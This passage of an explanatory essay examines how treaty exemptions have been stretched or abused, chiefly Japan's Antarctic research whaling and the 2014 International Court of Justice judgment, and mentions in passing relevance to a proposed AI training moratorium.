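# Abuse of research and peaceful-purpose exemptions in international treaties, and what it implies for an AI training moratorium

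## How treaties ban an activity and still permit some of it

An exemption, also called a carve-out, is a treaty clause that permits, for a named purpose, an activity the treaty otherwise bans or limits. In 1982 the members of the main whaling treaty adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling, but each government may still license the killing of whales for research. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lets its members keep disease agents for medicine and protective work. Other treaties have similar clauses for nuclear power, certain pesticides and medical opiates. Some governments have used such clauses to continue the activity the treaty was meant to stop, and others have been accused of doing so. Proposals for an international moratorium on training the most capable AI models also contain exemptions, and their drafters face choices that earlier treaty drafters faced.

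### Why a flat ban is rare

Most of what treaties try to ban is dual-use, meaning it has both permitted and prohibited uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for a bomb. A laboratory that tests vaccines has to keep the pathogen they protect against. A ban on the material or the equipment would therefore block nuclear power and vaccines as well as weapons, and few governments would sign it.

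Even governments that support a ban want it to include exemptions. The United States gave up biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty obliged it to, and decided to destroy its stockpile, but it kept a defensive research programme and small quantities of agents for laboratory use (Goldblat 1997, *The Biological Weapons Convention*).

For states with no weapons to surrender, the permitted uses may be much of the benefit of joining a treaty. The chemical and biological weapons conventions impose disarmament duties and also promote the peaceful use of science (Bertha 2023, *Interconnectivity of CBW Regimes in Light of Advances of Science and Technology*). Members of the biological convention promise one another the "fullest possible" exchange of materials and equipment for peaceful ends. Goldblat reports that when a group of industrial countries began to restrict such exports, other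 members called the controls discriminatory because they fall mainly on developing countries. Those states would probably not join a treaty that banned civil uses altogether.

Treaties sometimes ban an object outright if it has only one use. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use of disease agents, with no exception for peaceful purposes. This part of the ban is narrow, because the United States reads it as covering equipment only if the design shows that the item could have no other use or that its makers intended it for hostile use. Goldblat thinks few items would meet that standard. In practice, the ban depends mostly on the other half of the article, which contains the peaceful-purpose exemption.

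### Four places to write an exemption

Drafters can put the exemption inside the definition of what they are banning. The biological convention bans any agent or toxin whose type or quantity is not justified by a prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purpose. The lawyer Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...*, an introductory note for the United Nations, calls this a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion. The more common name is general-purpose criterion, meaning a rule that bans materials by their purpose rather than by a fixed list. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also has one. It defines toxic chemicals as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", provided that the types and quantities fit those purposes. Chayes, Meselson and Smith, in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status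 of Riot Control Agents*, used that wording to argue that the rule also covers tear gas, a point then in some dispute.

A general-purpose criterion has the advantage of covering new substances as soon as they are made. Its drawback is that the same substance can be lawful or unlawful depending on what its holder intends to do with it. Goldblat observes that nobody can verify intentions, that parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have never agreed how much of an agent each peaceful purpose requires, and that they do not have to declare what they hold.

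A treaty can instead let each state license the exempt activity itself. Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention, as set out in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (International Court of Justice, 2014), allows a government to grant its own nationals special permits to kill whales for scientific research, with whatever limits on number and other conditions it "thinks fit". The government must report each permit to the International Whaling Commission, the treaty's governing body, but does not need the commission's consent.

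With licences of this kind, a state can claim that the exemption is self-judging, meaning that the state alone decides whether the conditions are met. When Switzerland ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, it similarly reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment counted as a weapon or means of delivery. The United States objected that no state should make such decisions unilaterally. If each member could set the limits of a ban for itself, it could exempt the activities the ban was meant to prevent.

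Third, a treaty can permit some of an activity by recognising the parties' right to it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises a right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. States without nuclear weapons hold this right and promise not to acquire such weapons. In return, they accept safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that civil nuclear material is not diverted. A state that relies on a right does not have to justify each use beforehand, and a critic has to show that the state has exceeded the right.

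Under the last arrangement, the parties jointly grant exemptions, usually for a year at a time. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, phased out the fumigant methyl bromide but allowed yearly "critical-use exemptions" for users with no feasible alternative. A would-be user must request the exemption, and the other members set the amount allowed.

### Four ways an exemption fails

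The word "abuse" covers several quite different things, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from running them together.

| Failure | What happens | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched exemption | Open activity that a state claims is exempt although its scale or design does not fit the stated purpose | Japan's Antarctic research whaling, which Japan defended as science under Article VIII | Arguable until a body with authority rules, as a court did on Japan's programme in 2014 |
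| Cover | Use of an exempt purpose as a false description of secret prohibited work | The Soviet biological weapons programme, whose existence Moscow denied | A violation, once the facts are established |
| Latent capacity | Ability to do the prohibited thing quickly, built up through activity that is itself permitted | Civil uranium enrichment, which its owners defend as a treaty right | Lawful in itself |
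| Over-generous allocation | The parties jointly grant more than the purpose needs | Early methyl bromide exemptions, according to critics; growers answered that they had no workable substitute | Lawful, because the parties decided it |

When a state uses permitted work as cover for banned work, the dispute is about facts, and there is little left to argue about the law once investigators know what work was done. The Soviet Union declared that it had no biological weapons, which Goldblat says "turned out to be untrue". It did not claim that the convention allowed it to make them.

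When a state is accused of stretching an exemption, the facts are mostly in the open, and the dispute is over what the words permit and how much activity the stated purpose can justify. Sometimes a court settles the dispute, but often nobody does. India called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful explosion, and no tribunal ever ruled on whether that description was consistent with its undertakings. Listing such a case as a violation would mean taking the accuser's side without a judgment, but the absence of a ruling does not clear the accused either.

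Latent capacity is the hardest of the four for a lawyer to deal with, because there may be no breach until the final step, when it could be too late to do much. The treaty may even protect the work that builds the capacity. When members jointly decide on an allocation, their decision is evidence of how they interpret the treaty. An allocation that is too large is therefore usually a policy failure rather than a breach, and members can correct it by voting for a smaller one.

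A laboratory may fit more than one of these descriptions when seen from outside. Goldblat warns that defensive preparations against biological attack can look just like offensive ones at certain stages, so secrecy leads to accusations against honest work and can also hide dishonest work.

### How to read the text

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out international law's settled method for interpreting disputed wording. Under Article 31, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the rest of the treaty, its preamble and annexes, and any side agreements the parties made when they concluded it. Interpreters also consider later agreements among the parties about the treaty's meaning, and later practice that shows they agree on it. Article 32 lets interpreters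 use the drafting history to confirm a reading, or to settle one where the text remains obscure or leads to an absurd result.

States must interpret treaties and, under Article 26, perform them in good faith. A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join.

It matters little in practice that the Vienna Convention seems to leave out the whaling, nuclear and biological agreements. The convention came into force only in 1980 and does not by itself apply to earlier treaties, but LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in a treaty database, describes it as a codification of established customary law, which binds states whatever the date of the treaty.

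The biological convention does not define "peaceful purposes". Tuzmukhamedov suggests that the negotiating record could help determine which agents the ban covers, as Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would allow. According to Goldblat, the negotiators explained that "prophylactic" meant diagnosis, therapy and immunisation, while "protective" meant equipment such as masks, air filters, detectors and decontamination gear. They also ruled out keeping agents for retaliation or deterrence. But "other peaceful purposes" remained unclear, and Goldblat only assumes that it includes scientific experiments.

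Whaling is a harder example because the ordinary meaning of the treaty's words seemed to conflict with its purpose. Japan relied on the text of Article VIII, which lets a government set such conditions as it "thinks fit". Judge Xue of the International Court of Justice conceded that this claim was not untenable on the plain words, but concluded that the article conferred no "self-defined right" (*Separate opinion of Judge Xue*, 2014). She reasoned that the treaty was meant to conserve whale stocks as well as to exploit them, and that good faith required a government to use its discretion properly and reasonably. The court's majority also held that whether a state's whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception", though Xue criticised them for leaving that sentence unexplained.

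The International Court of Justice found that neither a restrictive nor an expansive reading of the exemption in Article VIII was justified. Drafters who want an exemption read narrowly should therefore say so in the treaty rather than rely on judges to read it that way.

### Who decides

Interpreting a treaty correctly is of limited use if nobody has the power to impose that interpretation. International courts can hear a dispute between states only if those states have consented. Australia could sue Japan over whaling because both countries had filed declarations accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Even then, Japan argued, unsuccessfully, that an exclusion in Australia's declaration barred the case.

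Expert committees are easier to convene and much weaker. The whaling commission's Scientific Committee reviews research permits before governments issue them, but Xue points out that the review imposes no binding duties beyond procedural ones. A government can therefore issue a permit despite the committee's criticism.

The biological convention lets a member complain to the UN Security Council. Goldblat is rightly sceptical of this route. The complaint must include "all possible evidence", which few states have the means to collect. The UN Charter gives the council no general authority to check compliance with arms control agreements, and any of its five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union was one of the five, so it could have vetoed action on a complaint about its own programme.

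Nobody decides the remaining cases. The nuclear treaty is backed by a standing inspectorate, but the biological convention has no implementing body. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, links this gap to past violations. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins to its allies for use against resistance forces in Laos and Cambodia. The UN Secretary-General sent two groups of experts to investigate, and neither reached a conclusion. The accusation was about use, not an exemption, but it shows that a serious charge can go unresolved when no institution has the access or authority to settle it.

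### How the cases were chosen

The cases in the following sections come from treaties where the wording of the exemption, the disputed conduct and the state's defence are all on record. Together they cover all four places where drafters can write an exemption. They include the chemical weapons and narcotics treaties, which set numerical limits on permitted amounts, so less depends on how anyone describes their purpose.

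The well-known cases are not a random sample. Notorious failures are recorded in court judgments, defectors' memoirs or inspectors' reports, while hardly anyone writes the history of an exemption that worked and led to a vaccine or a research paper. A count of well-known cases would therefore make exemptions look more dangerous than they are, though it would also miss abuse that was never discovered, which biases it the other way. The cases can show how exemptions fail and which wording made failure easier, but not how often exemptions fail.

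## Scientific whaling from the 1946 convention to 2005

Governments agreed to a research exemption for whaling in 1937, 45 years before they voted to halt commercial whaling. It was at first a minor clause that let biologists take protected whales. After the halt took effect, Japan relied on almost the same wording to keep a fleet in the Antarctic for 18 seasons, killing more than 6,700 minke whales.

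### What the drafters expected

The 1946 whaling convention took its research exemption from an earlier treaty. Article 10 of the 1937 *Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling*, as reprinted by the Marine Mammal Commission, already provides for research permits in the same "thinks fit" wording.

That treaty left most commercial whaling legal. It protected gray whales, right whales, calves and mothers with calves, set minimum lengths for four other species, and closed some seas and seasons. A biologist who wanted to dissect a calf therefore needed a permit. Whaling companies had little reason to describe their work as research, because they could hunt full-grown blue or fin whales in season without a permit and with no overall limit on numbers.

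Little evidence survives of how much research whaling the 1946 drafters had in mind. New Zealand (2013), which intervened at the International Court of Justice to oppose Japan's reading of the clause, quoted the conference chairman's introduction of the draft. He said that it exempted "certain scientific investigations" from the conservation rules for ordinary commercial whaling. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, goes further, saying that the drafters did not intend the clause to facilitate commercial whaling. The chairman's remark fits that view, but he gave no number of whales, and the word "certain" hardly implies a numerical limit.

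The 1946 convention does impose some duties on governments that issue permits. They must report each permit, send in their scientific results at least once a year where practicable, and see that the permit-holders process the carcasses.

### Article VIII phrase by phrase

Article VIII of the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) opens with the words "Notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention". Japan argued that these words made the article "free-standing", so that no other provision could narrow it. New Zealand replied that they apply only to the granting of a permit. If they already exempted research whaling from the whole convention, it argued, the drafters would not have needed to add, later in the same paragraph, that such whaling is "exempt from the operation of this Convention". The International Court of Justice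 read the article together with the rest of the treaty. But it agreed that whaling which meets the article's conditions is exempt from the commercial ban, so those conditions matter more than the opening words.

The "nationals" who receive special permits can be organisations as well as people. A permit covers killing, taking and "treating" whales (processing them on a factory ship or on land).

The killing must be "for purposes of scientific research", a phrase the convention does not define. About 40 international environmental agreements mention scientific research without defining it, according to *Whales, science, and scientific whaling in the International Court of Justice* (Mangel, 2016). Mangel was Australia's expert witness in its case against Japan.

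The permit is subject to "such restrictions as to number" and other conditions as the government "thinks fit". Grammatically, this discretion covers the number of whales and the conditions of the hunt, but not the research purpose. In practice, the number and the purpose are hard to separate, because a catch far larger than the research needs is evidence that research is not the real purpose. Japan told the International Court of Justice that the article expressly reserves the choice of research methods and sample sizes to the government. The text sets no limit on the catch, either as a fixed number or as a share of the whale population.

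The second paragraph requires permit-holders to process the carcasses "so far as practicable", and the government that issued the permit directs what happens to the proceeds. The 1937 agreement had required the fullest possible use of every whale, but it seems to have exempted research whales from this and all its other duties. The 1946 drafters put a processing duty in the exemption itself. The paragraph does not require anyone to sell the meat, but Australia, Japan and New Zealand all accepted that it allows sales.

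### The 1982 moratorium and Japan's objection

By 1982 the commission had a poor record of managing whaling. Whalers made the largest annual catch in history around 1960, well after the convention came into force, and Mangel describes several failed attempts at better management later. In 1982 the members voted to set every catch limit for "commercial purposes" at zero, starting with the 1985/86 Antarctic season and the 1986 coastal season, so that whale stocks could recover while scientists worked out a safer way to set quotas. Closing the hunt for all stocks, rather than stock by stock, was controversial.

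The vote did not change Article VIII, but it made research permits much more valuable. Permits had previously let companies take a few protected animals in addition to their legal commercial catch, but once all commercial limits were zero, permits gave them access to whales of any kind.

Under Article V of the convention, a government that objects to a new rule in time is not bound by it until it withdraws the objection. Japan objected, as did Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union, and its fleet kept hunting commercially without research permits. It killed 1,941 Antarctic minke whales in each of the 1985/86 and 1986/87 seasons, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*. Japan withdrew its objection in 1986. The Animal Welfare Institute attributes the withdrawal to pressure from the United States. In the 1987/88 season, Japanese ships returned to the Antarctic with research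 permits.

### JARPA's design and catch

The new programme was the Japanese Whale Research Program under Special Permit in the Antarctic, or JARPA. In its 1987 plan, Japan proposed to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year in two areas of the Southern Ocean. It later dropped the sperm whales and cut the minke sample to 300. Japan told the International Court of Justice that it had lengthened the research period so that smaller yearly samples could still give accurate results. From the 1995/96 season, it raised the yearly minke sample to 400, plus or minus 10 per cent.

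Japan's explanation is statistically reasonable, since a researcher can often trade a large sample over a few years for a smaller one over many. It also means that the research question alone did not determine the yearly catch. Japan could have defended either 825 or 300 whales a year for the same research, depending on how long it planned to continue. An outside reviewer judging whether the catch was too large would have had to examine the length of the programme as well.

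JARPA's two original stated objectives were to estimate biological characteristics of the minke population, such as its death rate, in order to improve management of the stock, and to study the role of whales in the Antarctic ecosystem. Between 1995 and 1997 Japan added two more, on the effects of environmental change and on how the minke whales divide into separate stocks. Mangel objects that the population estimates were relevant to a quota-setting method that was already obsolete.

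The catches stayed close to the permitted maximum. In the first eight seasons they ranged from 241 to 330, exactly 10 per cent above the nominal 300. In nine of the ten seasons after the increase, the fleet killed between 438 and 452 whales, around the top of the permitted range. The International Whaling Commission's yearly figures total 6,816 for the whole programme, including whales that crews killed but lost.

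JARPA still caught far fewer whales each year than the hunt it replaced, between about an eighth and a quarter of what Japan had taken in its last commercial seasons in the Antarctic. This counts against the simplest accusation, that Japan only relabelled its old hunt, but it does not show that the research required killing several hundred whales a year.

### Who held the permits and who sold the meat

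Japan issued the permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation with the legal status of a public-benefit corporation. It was established in 1987, the year JARPA began. Sales of the meat in Japan helped fund the research.

The convention made this arrangement easy because it requires permit-holders to process the whales but lets the government decide where the proceeds go. A government can return them to the programme that killed the whales, but it could also send them to the treasury or to a fund unrelated to whaling. The duty not to waste carcasses is therefore a good defence of processing the meat but a weaker defence of using the proceeds to fund research.

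Any institute that depends on meat sales also has a financial reason to prefer lethal methods and large samples, even if its scientists are sincere, because counting whales from a ship or tagging them by satellite produces no income. That incentive does not prove that money determined JARPA's sample size, and the cut from 825 whales to 300 suggests that income was not the only consideration. The International Court of Justice later held that selling meat to fund research does not by itself put a permit outside Article VIII, but that a state may not kill extra whales to raise the funds.

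### Permit catches before and after 1986

Research whaling was small in scale before the moratorium. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures* puts Japan's total at 840 whales under special permit in the preceding 31 years, or about 27 a year. WWF campaigns against whaling, but if its figure is right, JARPA alone killed about 14 times as many each year. Japan also started a second programme in the North Pacific. Its permit catch there, including whales taken near the coast, grew from 21 in 1994 to 314 in 2004.

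Three other countries issued permits in these years. The totals below come from adding up the commission's figures.

| Country | Period | Whales killed under permit | Commercial whaling in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (Antarctic only) | 1987/88 to 2004/05 | 6,816 minke | None in the Antarctic |
| Iceland | 1986 to 1989 | 292 fin and 70 sei | None |
| Iceland | 2003 to 2005 | 101 minke | None |
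| Norway | 1988 to 1994 | 289 minke | Resumed in 1993 |
| South Korea | 1986 | 69 minke | None |

Iceland had not objected to the moratorium, so it could not lawfully continue commercial whaling as a member of the commission. Instead, it issued research permits under Article VIII. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by several campaign groups, calls the hunt commercial and says that Iceland exported most of the products to Japan. Members of the commission had agreed by consensus in 1986 that products of research whaling should go mainly to local consumers. In 1987 and again in 1989, they asked Iceland to reconsider its research catches, but these requests were not binding. Iceland ended the programme in 1990 and left the commission in 1992. It resumed research whaling in 2003, after rejoining. South Korea also hunted whales under research permits,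 for one season.

Norway is a useful comparison because it kept its objection. It took no commercial catch from 1988 to 1992, then resumed commercial whaling without needing a research permit. Its research catch never exceeded 95 whales in a year and ended after 1994, while its commercial catch reached 388 in 1996. One country is weak evidence, but these figures suggest that a government with a lawful commercial hunt has much less use for the research exemption.

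All four countries began these programmes as their commercial whaling stopped, which looks suspicious but also has an innocent explanation. For decades scientists had obtained much of their data from whales that companies killed anyway. The 1937 agreement required records of the species, sex and length of every whale processed, and Article VIII describes the continuous collection of data from commercial operations as "indispensable" to managing the stocks. When the companies stopped hunting, the data stopped too, and a government that wanted to continue collecting it had to find another source.

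### Japan's case for killing whales

Japan argued that it needed data on whale stocks to contest the moratorium. The convention requires the commission to base its rules on "scientific findings", so a government that wants a zero quota lifted has to produce such findings. In its JARPA plan, Japan promised an estimate of the minke stock that would help resolve the members' "divergent views on the moratorium". Hoping to resume commercial whaling does not disqualify such research, since the convention's preamble names the "orderly development of the whaling industry" as an aim.

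Japan argued that it had to kill whales, rather than only count them, largely to determine their ages. Biologists estimate a minke whale's age by counting the layers in a waxy plug in its ear canal, which they cannot remove from a living animal. Without ages, it is difficult to work out how fast a population matures or how many of its members die naturally each year. This was a serious argument, and when the International Court of Justice examined JARPA's successor, it accepted that non-lethal methods could not supply at least some of the data. But the need to kill some whales did not establish how many Japan had to kill, or whether anyone needed the resulting estimates to set a safe quota.

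Japan could defend selling the meat by citing Article VIII, which required it to process the whales it killed as far as practicable. Throwing the meat away would have been harder to reconcile with that article than selling it.

### Why the Scientific Committee could not refuse a permit

The commission's Scientific Committee, set up in 1950, could judge such claims. In 1979 the commission added the committee's advance review of permits to its rules. From the mid-1980s the committee used guidelines that the commission had issued or endorsed.

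The review remained advisory because Article VIII lets governments grant the permits, and the commission could not easily have given its scientists a veto. The commission's recommendations do not bind members. A binding rule would have needed a three-quarters majority, and any government that objected in time would not have been bound by it. Japan could also have argued that the article's words "notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention" override such a rule, since the commission's rules are legally part of the convention.

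Even the committee's advice was often less clear than it might have been. Governments nominate most of its scientists, so nominees of the country seeking a permit can take part in the discussion. The International Court of Justice noted that when members disagree, the committee generally reports their differing views to the commission rather than adopting the majority view. A government could therefore face heavy scientific criticism without a formal finding against its programme.

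JARPA ended with the 2004/05 season. In November 2005 Japan launched a larger successor, JARPA II, 13 months before the Scientific Committee held its final review of JARPA.

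## The 2014 judgment in Whaling in the Antarctic

On 31 May 2010 Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice over JARPA II, the programme that had replaced JARPA in 2005. Australia called it "merely a guise" for commercial whaling. Japan answered that it was science and therefore exempt from the moratorium under Article VIII. New Zealand intervened without becoming a party to the case. At hearings in June and July 2013, each side's lawyers cross-examined the other side's scientists. The court ruled against Japan on 31 March 2014. To decide the case, the judges needed a way to check a claim of scientific purpose without doing the science themselves.

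### The programme and the complaint

Japan planned to kill 850 minke whales a year, plus or minus 10 per cent, along with 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. JARPA had not targeted either of the larger species. The new programme would run in six-year phases with no end date.

The plan had four objectives: to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, to model competition between whale species, to track shifts in the boundaries between stocks, and to improve the procedure for setting minke catch limits. The work on competition drew on the krill surplus hypothesis, which holds that whalers killed so many large whales that minkes had more krill to eat and multiplied. Now that fin and humpback whales are recovering, they may be outcompeting minkes. Mangel called this the "only clearly identifiable hypothesis" in the programme. Japan replied that it wanted to build a model of the ecosystem in which krill surplus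 was one of several possible explanations, not to verify the hypothesis.

Some features of the hunt supported Japan's account. Its ships followed planned routes, including through waters with few whales, and killed whales of the target species that they met within three nautical miles of the route. When they met a school, they took two whales at random. Japan contrasted this with commercial whaling, in which crews take valuable species and mostly larger animals.

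Australia accused Japan of breaking three of the commission's binding rules: the zero limit on commercial catches, the ban on commercial whaling in the Southern Ocean Sanctuary, and a ban on factory ships hunting any whales except minkes. It also claimed that Japan had not followed the procedure for submitting permits to the Scientific Committee. The first three claims, but not the procedural one, depended on whether Article VIII covered the programme.

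### A test that leaves science undefined

The International Court of Justice asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research and, if so, whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research. To answer the second question, it examined whether the programme's design, scale and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives, which is a proportionality test. A programme that involves research can still fail this test.

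The court would not judge the scientific merit of Japan's objectives or ask whether it had found the best way to pursue them. New Zealand had wanted a stricter rule requiring the state to limit the catch to the lowest number the research needs. Under the court's test, a government may choose a larger sample than another scientist would, as long as it can give good reasons.

Japan claimed a "margin of appreciation", or discretion to which judges defer when reviewing a government's assessment. For most of the case it argued that the court could intervene only if Japan's decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. The court agreed that Article VIII lets a government refuse a permit or set its conditions, but held that a government cannot decide alone whether the whaling is for research. If each government's own view were decisive, the words "for purposes of scientific research"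 would restrict nobody. The court therefore expected Japan, which had issued the permits, to explain the objective basis for its decision.

Near the end of the hearings, Japan moved closer to its opponents by agreeing that the test was whether a state's decision is "objectively reasonable", in the sense that coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence support it. The dissenting judges later argued that Japan had agreed to a narrower test than the one the majority applied.

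Australia also wanted the court to define scientific research, and proposed four criteria drawn mainly from Mangel's evidence. Research should ask defined, achievable questions that matter for conserving and managing whales. It should use appropriate methods, killing whales only where no other method would work. It should be peer reviewed, and it should not harm the whale stock.

The court did not accept that a programme must meet all four to count as research:

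- The experts on both sides agreed that research should start from particular questions, but they disagreed about how specific a hypothesis has to be.
- Article VIII expressly contemplates killing. Australia relied on resolutions of the whaling commission, but Japan had not supported many of them, so they could not show that the parties agreed on the treaty's meaning. The resolutions adopted by consensus asked governments only to consider non-lethal methods.
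- Peer review is common practice among scientists, but the convention provides for review by the Scientific Committee instead.
- Everyone agreed that research must not harm whale stocks, but Australia did not claim that JARPA II would harm them.

In the court's view, Australia had described what one expert considered well-conceived research, and had not interpreted the words of the treaty. The judges declined to define "scientific research" themselves. This was prudent, because a definition based on good practice could turn a badly designed study into illegal whaling and draw judges into unsettled scientific arguments. But it also made the requirement easy to meet for most governments with a fisheries institute. JARPA II met it because its objectives fell within categories that the Scientific Committee recognised, and because scientific staff collected and analysed data systematically.

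Australia also cited evidence about Japan's motives. In 1983 a Japanese official said that the aim was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another", and the next year a government study group recommended research whaling as a way to continue whaling in the Southern Ocean. Japan said that it had begun the research to fill gaps in the data and that Australia had taken such statements out of context.

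The court did not need to decide who was right about this. It observed that states often pursue several goals with one policy, and that an official's wish to continue whaling does not stop a programme from being for research. But such a wish cannot justify a larger catch than the research needs. A reasonable research programme may also preserve jobs or keep a fleet in service, but only as a side effect.

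### Lethal methods and scale

The court named seven elements that help show whether a programme is reasonable: the decision to use lethal methods, the scale of their use, the method for choosing sample sizes, the gap between the target catch and the actual catch, the time frame, the scientific output, and cooperation with other researchers.

Japan won part of the argument on lethal methods. Both sides agreed that examining a whale's internal organs or stomach contents requires killing it. Australia's experts questioned whether ages read from ear plugs were reliable and whether more stomach samples would add much to what biologists already knew about minke diets. Japan's expert, the Norwegian scientist Lars Walløe, disagreed. The International Court of Justice treated this as a difference of scientific opinion and found that killing whales was not in itself unreasonable.

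Japan did less well on whether it had looked for ways to kill fewer whales. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014), the research plan should have included some analysis of non-lethal methods because the commission's resolutions called for one, Japan itself said it killed no more whales than it considered necessary, and non-lethal techniques had advanced considerably in the previous 20 years. The court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether such methods were feasible, either when it set the sample sizes or later. Japan lost on this point because it had not examined the alternatives, but the court did not hold that it had to use them. Such an analysis was possible, since the Fisheries Agency of Japan later reported that it had examined one non-lethal method, estimating age from DNA in small tissue samples, for the programme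 that followed.

JARPA II's minke target was about double JARPA's in its last years, and the new programme added two species. Japan said that JARPA II had different and more sophisticated objectives, and that concern about climate change called for a new kind of research. But the International Court of Justice found considerable overlap between the two plans' subjects, objectives and methods. Japan had also defended starting JARPA II before the review of JARPA by stressing the need for continuity. These arguments undermine each other, because the more JARPA II continued the old programme, the less reason there was to double the catch, while if it was really new, Japan could have waited for the review. The court concluded that strictly scientific considerations had not driven the sample sizes or the launch date.

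### How the choice of parameters sets the quota

The dispute over sample sizes is easier to follow with an example. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether the share of mature female whales that are pregnant has fallen from 50 per cent. She examines one group of females in an early period and an equal group in a later one. She accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a change that did not happen, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that did. Both are common conventions. The number of females she needs in each period is then approximately

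n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the earlier share, p₂ is the later share, and 7.85 is the constant that follows from her two conventions. To detect a fall from 50 to 40 per cent, she needs 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 females in each period. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a change half as large takes about four times as many whales.

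| Fall in pregnancy rate to be detected | Females needed in each period | Per year, if each period lasts 6 years | Per year, if each period lasts 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 30% | 91 | 16 | 8 |
| 50% to 40% | 385 | 65 | 33 |
| 50% to 45% | 1,563 | 261 | 131 |

The research question is the same throughout the table, but the yearly catch ranges from 8 to 261. The catch also rises if she wants a 90 per cent chance of detecting the fall to 40 per cent, which takes 515 females in each period instead of 385. If only half the whales her crew catches are mature females, she has to double the catch.

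Each of these choices can be legitimate. If a fall of five percentage points is the smallest change that would alter a catch limit, a large sample makes sense. But a government that wanted a large quota could choose a small effect and a short period, put them into a textbook formula, and present the resulting sample size as a scientific requirement. An outsider can tell these cases apart only if the planners explain why they need to detect an effect of that size within that time.

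JARPA II's calculations were more complicated than this. They used several measurements for each species and a five-step process to turn them into a target. The International Court of Justice said it could not decide whether one value for a variable was scientifically better than another. It looked instead for the reasons behind Japan's choices and found "scant analysis and justification". The experts on both sides agreed that Japan's method for setting the minke sample size lacked transparency.

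Japan's choice of research periods was especially hard to explain given its aim of modelling competition among minke, fin and humpback whales. It used a six-year period for minkes but a 12-year period for the other two species, which lowered their yearly samples, and it did not explain how the different periods fitted the aim of comparing all three. By its own calculations, the fin and humpback samples were too small to provide information the programme needed. They were therefore too small to support the comparison between species that Japan used to justify killing 850 minkes a year.

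### Target and catch

The whales Japan actually killed bore little relation to its plan, as the International Court of Justice found when it compared the two.

| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10 per cent | 853 in 2005/06, about 450 in several later seasons, 170 in 2010/11, 103 in 2012/13 |
| Fin | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons, ten of them in the first |
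| Humpback | 50 | None |

Japan had suspended the humpback hunt in 2007 for non-scientific reasons, but its permits still authorised it. The court attributed the low catches of fin and humpback whales largely to politics and logistics.

Japan's failure to meet its catch targets is awkward evidence against its whaling programme, since opponents of whaling would not have wanted it to catch more whales. The court was concerned that Japan then kept the same objectives and targets every year, while telling the court that a much smaller catch could still produce meaningful results. The court inferred that the targets had been larger than the research reasonably required.

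Japan's position was less contradictory than that inference suggests. A researcher who planned for 850 whales and obtained 103 can still detect large changes, though they may miss small ones. But Japan would then have had to accept less precision than it had used to justify the target, or extend the research period. The court found that it had revised neither its objectives nor its methods. Japan also caught no humpbacks and very few fin whales, so it had little new material from dead whales for its model of competition between species.

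### Time frame, output and cooperation

Japan said that JARPA II had no end date because monitoring an ecosystem is continuing work. That is a reasonable description of monitoring, and the plan did provide for a review after each six-year phase. The court still thought that a "time frame with intermediary targets" would have been more appropriate. It took that phrase from guidelines the commission endorsed in 2008, three years after the programme began. The criticism therefore applies less strongly to the original design than to Japan's failure to adapt it later.

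By the time of the judgment, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme. Neither related to the programme's objectives, and both used data from whales caught during its feasibility study. Woroni, a student newspaper at the Australian National University, reported that the two papers used nine whales. It also reported on a third paper, published in February 2014 after the hearings had ended. That paper used the stomach contents of 1,828 JARPA II whales and found that the amount of krill in minke stomachs had fallen by almost a third over 20 years. It fit the programme's objectives, but the newspaper questioned whether the finding was new or needed so many whales.

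Counting papers is a crude way to judge a long monitoring programme, because its results may take years to appear. Pastene, Fujise and Hatanaka, scientists at the institute that held the permits, listed further results for the Scientific Committee's 2014 review, including trend analyses of the combined JARPA and JARPA II data. The committee had not completed its first periodic review when the court ruled. Even so, two papers unrelated to the objectives were a poor result for a programme whose first six-year phase had ended in 2011.

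The evidence on cooperation was the weakest. The International Court of Justice said it would have expected a programme about the Antarctic ecosystem to collaborate more with other institutions, in Japan and abroad. A lack of partners may show that a programme is isolated or unpopular, but it is weak evidence of why the programme kills whales.

The court relied on the combined weight of the seven elements and treated none of them as decisive. It concluded that JARPA II broadly involved scientific research, but that the evidence did not establish that the program's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its objectives. The evidence also suggested that funding considerations had played a role in the design. The court therefore held that the permits fell outside Article VIII.

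### Votes and remedy

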